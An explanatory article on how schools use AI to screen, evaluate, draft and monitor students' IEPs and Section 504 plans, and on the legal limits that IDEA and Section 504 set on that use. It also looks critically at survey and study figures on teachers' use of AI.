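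Under Section 504, eCFR's *Evaluation and placement* gives placement decisions to "a group of persons" that includes people who know the child, what the evaluation data mean and which placements are available. It doesn't name parents as members, though they can challenge the decision. Neither set of rules mentions AI. A group may therefore consider an AI tool's score as it would any valid test result, but the score can't be the only evidence, and software can't serve as a member of the group.

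The U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights released *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 20 November 2024 (Cooley, 2024). It uses 21 invented cases to show how such laws apply to AI. Each case describes facts that could lead the office to open an investigation, which is a much lower standard than finding that a school broke the law.

The Department revised the resource in January 2025 and has since rescinded it. The notice on the document is undated, but a Massachusetts blog post, Who-cester's *How AI violates civil rights* (2025), complained on 22 August 2025 that the Trump administration had removed the resource. The formal rescission probably came around the same time.

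IDEA, Section 504 and their regulations remain in force, and the resource stated that it created no new legal standards. A family can still make the same complaint but can't cite the resource's examples as the Department's current view. The examples remain useful because they show how an ordinary shortcut with an AI tool can break decades-old rules.

### From a first concern to a finding of eligibility

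Suppose Daniel, a fourth-grader, rarely finishes his work. A reading program reports that he answers slowly and often stops halfway through a passage. This use of AI is harmless if it leads his teacher to look more closely. Under the IDEA rules, screening a student to choose teaching strategies doesn't count as an evaluation, so the program's report can't establish that he is eligible for special education.

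An AI application can't rule out a student's disability either. In one of the Department's examples, a district screens students for speech and language disorders with an AI application and stops consulting specialists. The application wrongly flags students who are still learning English and misses several who have a disorder. The district then refuses to evaluate any student without a flag unless the parents submit a private diagnosis.

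As with an early-warning system's cut-off, the missing flag becomes the decision, even though the district calls the application a screening tool.

Daniel's parents consent to an evaluation. A school psychologist watches him in class, his teachers fill in questionnaires, and his mother describes how he does his homework. If the school needs a medical assessment to identify attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and has nobody qualified to do one, it must arrange one at no cost to the parents, according to the federal *Parent and Educator Resource Guide to Section 504*.

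AI can safely transcribe the interview with Daniel's mother if the psychologist checks the transcript. Asking a chatbot whether the notes point to ADHD is much riskier, because the school would be using it as an assessment without evidence that it is valid for that purpose. A summary can also affect the outcome by leaving something out. Daniel's mother mentions that he reads for an hour when the house is quiet, and if the summary omits this, the group may never discuss noise. The regulations require a school to document information from every source and consider it carefully, so the group needs access to the notes as well as the summary.

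The group must then decide whether Daniel has a disability that IDEA covers and whether he needs special education because of it. ADHD can qualify, but a student with ADHD who needs only accommodations would normally get a Section 504 plan instead. The group can't find him eligible if the main reason for his difficulties is poor teaching in reading or maths, or limited English. Software that uses only test scores can't easily separate these causes, because each can produce the same low score. A teacher who knows that Daniel had three substitutes last year can at least raise the possibility that poor teaching is the cause.

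An AI tool can write up the group's reasons after the discussion without doing harm. But if it fills in "not eligible" on the report before the discussion, the parents have to argue against a conclusion that nobody in the room reached.

Reversing a finding that a student is ineligible for special education can take most of a school year. In the Utah case where a lawyer cited invented decisions, the boy with autism lost his IDEA eligibility when he started sixth grade, over his parents' objections. According to NASET, he got a Section 504 plan, his decline worsened, and the team didn't find him eligible again until late May. A hearing officer later ruled for the district, so the case doesn't prove that the first decision was unlawful.

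### A plan that fits one child

*Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2017, is the leading case on what an IEP must achieve. Endrew was a boy with autism in Colorado whose plans had repeated much the same goals from year to year. The Court held that a school must offer a plan reasonably calculated to let a child make progress appropriate in light of his circumstances. It added that an IEP "is not a form document" and that judges can expect school officials to give "a cogent and responsive explanation" for their decisions.

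A chatbot can produce a plan that is very close to a form document. The table shows what a chatbot might write if a teacher asked for a plan for a fourth-grader with ADHD, and what Daniel's team might write from his evaluation.

| Part of the plan | Draft from the diagnosis alone | Version for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | Has difficulty sustaining attention | Works alone for about 6 minutes in a noisy room and 20 in a quiet one |
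| Annual goal | Will stay on task 80% of the time | Will finish a three-step maths task in class with one reminder, in 4 of 5 attempts |
| Accommodations | Extra time, a front seat, breaks | Written steps, one at a time, and a quiet place for independent work |

The draft is harmless as a reminder of what each part must contain, but it becomes the decision if the team changes only the wording. "Extra time, a front seat, breaks" is a sensible list, so nobody has an obvious reason to change it, and the team never discusses the quiet place that Daniel most needs. Automation bias makes this oversight more likely. The team could reduce the risk by listing his main difficulties from the evaluation before anyone opens the draft.

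A more detailed draft isn't necessarily safer. If a chatbot writes that Daniel "currently stays on task for 45% of the lesson" but nobody measured this, the figure becomes the starting point for judging his progress. He could then appear to improve or get worse even if his behaviour hasn't changed.

The Department's clearest example of drafting with AI involves Section 504 plans for students with diabetes. A district lets schools write the plans with generative AI but has no policy for reviewing them. Staff at one school use the output unchanged and tell parents that AI makes more effective choices than people. The parents discover that their children's plans are almost identical and that some don't match the children's needs. In the Department's view, the school may have denied these students a free appropriate public education (FAPE).

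A family might struggle to get a federal ruling on the content of such a plan. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions Section 504 Free Appropriate Public Education*, the civil rights office doesn't normally review the result of individual educational decisions if the district followed the required procedures. The office would therefore be more concerned about the lack of review by a knowledgeable group than about whether a particular accommodation was right. A school that held a ten-minute meeting and signed the same plans would be harder to challenge, at least through that office.

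### When a draft becomes the decision

IDEA also bars schools from making up their minds before they meet with parents, which lawyers call predetermination. The best-known example is *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education*, a 2004 decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a boy with autism named Zachary Deal. His parents wanted the district to provide intensive applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy he was already receiving privately.

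The court found that the district had decided not to offer the therapy "regardless of any evidence" about Zachary's needs or the success of his private programme. His parents attended the meetings, but nothing they said could have changed the result. Special Education Action's *What is Predetermination?* quotes the court's conclusion that the district's decision deprived them of meaningful participation and therefore denied Zachary a FAPE.

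Only some procedural mistakes deny a child a FAPE. Under the statute, which Special Education Action quotes, a hearing officer can find a denial if the mistake "significantly impeded" the parents' opportunity to take part in the decision.

Schools may still prepare for the meeting. According to District Administration, staff can have opinions beforehand if they are willing to listen to the parents. A conference handout from CADRE advises staff to write "DRAFT" on anything they prepare and to discuss a variety of placements. If Daniel's parents receive an AI draft a week early and have time to suggest changes, they could have more influence than if they were given a blank form at the meeting.

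Labeling the software's output doesn't help if staff can't change it. Suppose a district sets up its IEP software to recommend services from a menu that leaves out one-to-one help because it is expensive. Daniel's parents ask for an aide, and the teacher replies that the system doesn't offer one. The person who made the menu would have decided the matter without attending the meeting. That would resemble the *Deal* case, because the district would have ruled out a service before hearing any evidence about Daniel.

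This comparison is an extrapolation. In a June 2026 legal update published by NASET, Perry Zirkel called the Utah case the first appearance of AI in special education litigation, and it concerned invented citations rather than an AI-written plan. Courts may treat software menus differently if teachers can show that they regularly depart from the menu options.

The group decides on placement after the plan because it needs to know what support Daniel requires before deciding where he can get it. IDEA requires schools to educate students with disabilities alongside students without disabilities as far as is appropriate. Before considering a separate class, the group should therefore ask whether Daniel could manage in his present class with written steps and a quiet place to work.

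In another of the Department's cases, a district uses software trained on past IEPs to recommend placements for current students. The district used to put Black students with disabilities in separate settings more often, and the software likewise recommends separate settings more often for Black students and ordinary classes for white students with similar needs. A special education teacher objects, but the principal answers that the school doesn't have the resources to review every IEP.

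A more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that, among students with the same needs, the district put 60% of Black students and 30% of white students in separate classes. A model that predicted the district's past decisions perfectly would recommend separate classes at those rates. Removing race from the data might not help either, because other records can carry much of the same information. In the Department's case about discipline software, the program doesn't use race but still gives Black students higher risk scores, because it learned from a school that had punished them more often.

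### Tests, monitoring and discipline

A good plan can fail if it isn't applied when the student uses another tool. One of the Department's cases concerns a boy with ADHD who takes an adaptive test for a gifted programme. The test gives harder questions to students who answer quickly and correctly, and speed counts towards the score. The boy is distracted and answers slowly, so he gets easier questions and has less chance to show what he can do. His IEP allows him extra time, but the teacher thinks the allowance doesn't apply to this test.

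Extra time alone might not have been enough. If the software times each question, it can still score slow answers lower, even with another thirty minutes at the end. Daniel's school would have to turn off speed scoring or choose another test. Someone has to check this before buying the test, because the teacher in the room probably can't change how it works.

Exam proctoring software raises a similar problem. In a case set at a university, the software tracks students' eye movements and flags a student whose vision impairment makes her eyes move unusually. Her professor accuses her of cheating and she fails the exam. She appeals and asks to take future tests without the software, but the university doesn't respond to her request and threatens to expel her if the software flags her again. The software detected the movement correctly, but the professor made the accusation and could have withdrawn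 it after asking her one question.

AI can also fail as an accommodation. In another university case, a deaf engineering student receives AI captions that repeatedly get the technical terms wrong. The university knows and offers no alternative. It would learn little from the captions' average accuracy rate, since the software misses the words she needs for her degree.

A common mistake with monitoring software is to respond to a flag without reading the student's plan. One case describes a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder who has a compulsion to say certain swear words. His Section 504 plan documents the compulsion and includes instructions for how staff should respond. When he types some of the words in a chat on a school device, the software alerts the school and the principal punishes him immediately. The alert could have been harmless if it had led her to read his plan first.

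Another school uses software that treats frequent hall passes as a sign of poor mental well-being. It flags students with digestive conditions because they go to the toilet more often, and they have to leave class for meetings with a counsellor, which they say they don't need. The principal believes he can't ignore a flag. The Federation of American Scientists argues that there is little evidence that software for monitoring students' mental health works, so he has good reason to give the flag less weight than the students' explanation.

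Before a long suspension, IDEA requires a team that includes the parents to review whether the student's disability caused the behaviour. Repeated short removals can count as a long suspension and require the same review. NASET describes a Virginia case involving a kindergartner whose parents had told the school she had ADHD. She received several one-day suspensions, and at least once a week the school had her parents collect her early. A hearing officer ruled that the district should have held the review sooner, and in April 2026 a federal court upheld that part of the decision.

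A simple program could count suspensions and early pick-ups and alert the team when the total approaches the limit. It would prompt the team to decide on time without suggesting what to decide.

### What CDT's survey measured

In CDT's 2025 survey, the 57% of special education teachers who used AI for IEPs or Section 504 plans in the 2024–25 school year compared with 39% a year earlier. Laird and colleagues break the newer figure down by task:

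| Use of AI for an IEP or Section 504 plan | Share of 275 special education teachers |
|---|---|
| Finding trends in a student's progress to help set goals | 31% |
| Summarising a plan | 30% |
| Choosing specific accommodations | 28% |
| Writing only the narrative portion | 21% |
| Writing a plan in full | 15% |

The last figure, up from 8%, has drawn the most attention. NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* reports that these teachers were "relying entirely on AI" to develop IEPs. CDT's narrower item recorded teachers who used AI "to write an IEP and/or 504 plan in full", but not what they did with the result. It would count both a teacher who rewrote most of a complete draft and one who pasted it in unread. The figure is also a share of teachers, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote 15% of plans.

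*Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) keeps closer to CDT's wording. Ariana Aboulafia, who leads CDT's work on disability rights and technology, said in Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns* that the survey's numbers shouldn't be read as the share of teachers who develop whole IEPs with AI, since some use it only for one portion or for ideas. Her caution applies to the 57% figure.

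The 15% is about 41 of the 275 teachers. If the 275 were a simple random sample, the true figure would probably be between 11% and 19%. All 275 taught grades 6 to 12, so the survey doesn't cover the teachers who write plans for children Daniel's age.

The increase from 39% to 57% is too large to be chance alone, but CDT also changed the question. The 2024 question covered IEPs and ChatGPT or another generative AI platform. The 2025 question covered AI in general and, for part of the sample, Section 504 plans as well as IEPs. Teachers gave similar answers whether or not the question included 504 plans, so adding them probably made little difference, but asking about AI in general could have raised the figure.

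For decisions about students, the 28% who used AI to choose accommodations may matter more than the 15% who used it to write a full draft. The team still makes the decisions if it rewrites the draft, but not if everyone just accepts a short list of accommodations that AI chose.

K-12 Dive reports that 64% of parents and 63% of students with one of these plans thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in this way. But Laird and colleagues also found that 39% of students with a plan worried that an AI tool would treat them unfairly, compared with 25% of other students. Students with a plan were also more likely to worry about privacy (60% compared with 42%).

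Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) misreports a figure from CDT. It states that 73% of students with disabilities use AI for school-related tasks, compared with 63% of their peers. In CDT's own report, those are the shares who have had back-and-forth conversations with AI, which may have nothing to do with school.

### Whether AI-assisted goals are as good

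The study that both sides cite most often comes from Danielle Waterfield at the University of Virginia and Olivia Coleman at the University of Central Florida. Experienced special educators compared IEP goals that teachers had written with goals written with help from ChatGPT. They rated, for example, whether teachers could adapt the goals and use them in different classes. According to Blad, the ratings showed no statistical difference between the two sets.

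News reports have made the research on using AI to write IEP goals sound broader than it is. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Coleman as a comparison of whole IEPs, and says that using AI took significantly less time even after teachers had reviewed and changed the output. NPR cites research from the two universities for the claim that AI can help teachers write IEPs of "equal or higher quality". Goals are only one part of an IEP, and a good goal doesn't show that the services or the placement are right.

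A study may also find no difference because it is too small. With 20 goals in each group, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. With 100 in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4. Blad's account doesn't give the number of goals or raters, so it is better evidence that nobody found a difference than that the goals were equally good.

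The ratings also depend on what the raters can see. An experienced teacher can tell from the page whether a goal is clear and measurable, but she needs to know about Daniel to tell whether it addresses his main difficulty. The goal "Will stay on task 80% of the time" might even score well for being easy to use in different classes, although it leaves out the effect of noise.

In a 2024 study from the University of North Carolina, reviewers preferred goals written by teachers who had received advice on using ChatGPT to those written by a control group without training. The advice may have helped as much as the tool, for example by reminding teachers what a good goal contains. A literature review in NASET's journal finds that AI may improve the goals of less experienced teachers, while experienced teachers often write goals of similar quality with or without it.

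If this is right, a new teacher gains more from an AI draft than an experienced one does, but she is also less likely to notice that it leaves out something important. Her school could have an experienced colleague read her first few plans alongside the evaluations. None of these ratings measures whether students made more progress, which is the concern of the Supreme Court's standard.

### The hours saved

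Mesquite, a Texas district of about 38,000 students, developed an AI tool with the software company Panorama Education. Peetz Stephens reports that the tool gathers data from the district's other systems and points out patterns, such as falling attendance or a subject a student is struggling in. It also shows teachers which parts of the IEP template they have left empty, rather than making up content to fill them. Matthew Morris, the district's head of special education, said the tool doesn't dictate what help a student needs.

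Over 11 months, teachers reported that the time to develop an IEP fell from "up to three hours" to about 45 minutes. The first figure is a maximum and the second is an average, so the comparison exaggerates the typical saving. If the headline is right that preparation time halved, the earlier average was about 90 minutes. A teacher with 20 students would then save 15 hours a year, compared with 45 hours if every plan had previously taken three hours.

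Other teachers' estimates vary just as much. An assistive technology specialist in the Park Hill district told Education Week (2024) that AI could save up to 30 minutes per IEP. In her example, a teacher asks AI for a general reading goal and then adds the details about the student without AI. A teacher named Celeste told Edutopia that a solid IEP used to take four to six hours and that AI had cut this by more than half. These figures probably cover different parts of the work, and none was independently measured.

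The saving is also small compared with the whole workload. Elizabeth Bettini, who studies special education teachers' working conditions at Boston University, told Blad that these teachers work about 10 hours a week outside the school day, mainly on paperwork and managing cases. That is 360 hours over a 36-week school year. For a teacher with 20 students, Mesquite's tool would save 4% to 13% of those hours.

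The tool leaves more of the decision to the teacher than a chatbot that writes the plan would, but the patterns it shows still influence that decision. If it highlights Daniel's unfinished maths work because the district records that, and has no data on noise, the team may start with a maths goal. Amelia Vance, of the Public Interest Privacy Center, similarly warned Peetz Stephens that AI can give too much weight to one piece of information without showing that it has done so. She also objected that copying student data into another system creates another place from which it could leak.

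### Individual fit and overwork

CDT's main objection is that an IEP has to fit one child, while AI models find patterns across many. Aboulafia told NPR that such models are "to a certain extent, inherently incompatible" with a process that requires individual treatment. CDT's paper, quoted in Government Technology, warns that some tools use very little information about a student to produce an IEP that a teacher can copy and paste. Without significant editing, such a plan probably wouldn't meet IDEA's requirements.

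Blad reports that Georgia's guidance tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs, partly because a parent may see an AI-written goal as disconnected from the child. New York City leaves these documents to qualified professionals.

Many special education teachers think exhaustion is the greater danger. NPR reports that 45 states had shortages of these teachers in 2024–25. Government Technology cites a report in which former special educators in Illinois gave IEP paperwork as one of their main reasons for leaving. If a teacher leaves and the school can't replace her, Daniel may have nobody to carry out his plan, even if the plan is excellent.

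Mary Acebu, a middle school teacher in California, told NPR she used to arrive at 6:30 for an 8 o'clock start and sometimes took paperwork home. She now uses chatbots she has set up with state standards, checks everything they produce, and arrives half an hour before her students. Her colleague Paul Stone was sceptical until his caseload rose sharply. He would like the work split into "two jobs", one for paperwork and one for students.

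Acebu has a doctorate in instructional technology, which makes her unusually well prepared to use AI. One of her students learned to read after Acebu began using it, but there is no comparison to show how much the extra time contributed. Her account shows what a careful teacher can do with the hours she saves, but it can't be used to predict what most teachers will do.

The overworked teachers have a stronger argument when they compare AI drafts with the plans that schools wrote before. Many already used software with drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Coleman is reviewing 1,100 IEPs from before consumer AI tools became available, and told Blad she can often tell from the repeated language and objectives that the same teacher wrote a group of plans. A chatbot that asks what interests Daniel and when he loses concentration could produce a more individual draft than a menu.

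That doesn't fully answer CDT's objection. A parent who reads "will improve attention", a goal chosen from a menu, can see that it could apply to anyone. This is harder to notice when AI adds Daniel's name and his love of football to the same empty goal. The team therefore needs to check each part of the plan against the evaluation, and an exhausted teacher is less likely to do that well.

Aboulafia calls AI "a Band-Aid" for overwork, and Bettini suggests remedies that don't depend on AI, such as setting aside time for paperwork during the school day and having office staff schedule meetings, contact parents and make copies. These office tasks don't require a teacher's judgement about a student, so delegating them is less risky than delegating the choice of accommodations. Both remedies cost money, which may be why districts find software easier to buy.

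The two sides agree more about disclosure than about drafting. CDT recommends telling families in writing, ideally before the IEP meeting, whenever a school uses AI in developing a plan. Waterfield and Coleman's proposed framework would have teachers mark which content AI generated and record their edits. Mesquite didn't send families a separate notice, reasoning that the tool supports existing administrative work and doesn't change the IEP process. Vance would rather tell families and let them opt out.

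Mesquite's reasoning would be stronger if the tool only checked for empty boxes. A tool that suggests which of a student's difficulties deserve attention affects the discussion that parents have a legal right to join. With a marked draft, Daniel's mother could see that "a front seat" came from the software and that nobody had written about noise, and she could raise the noise problem before the plan was final.
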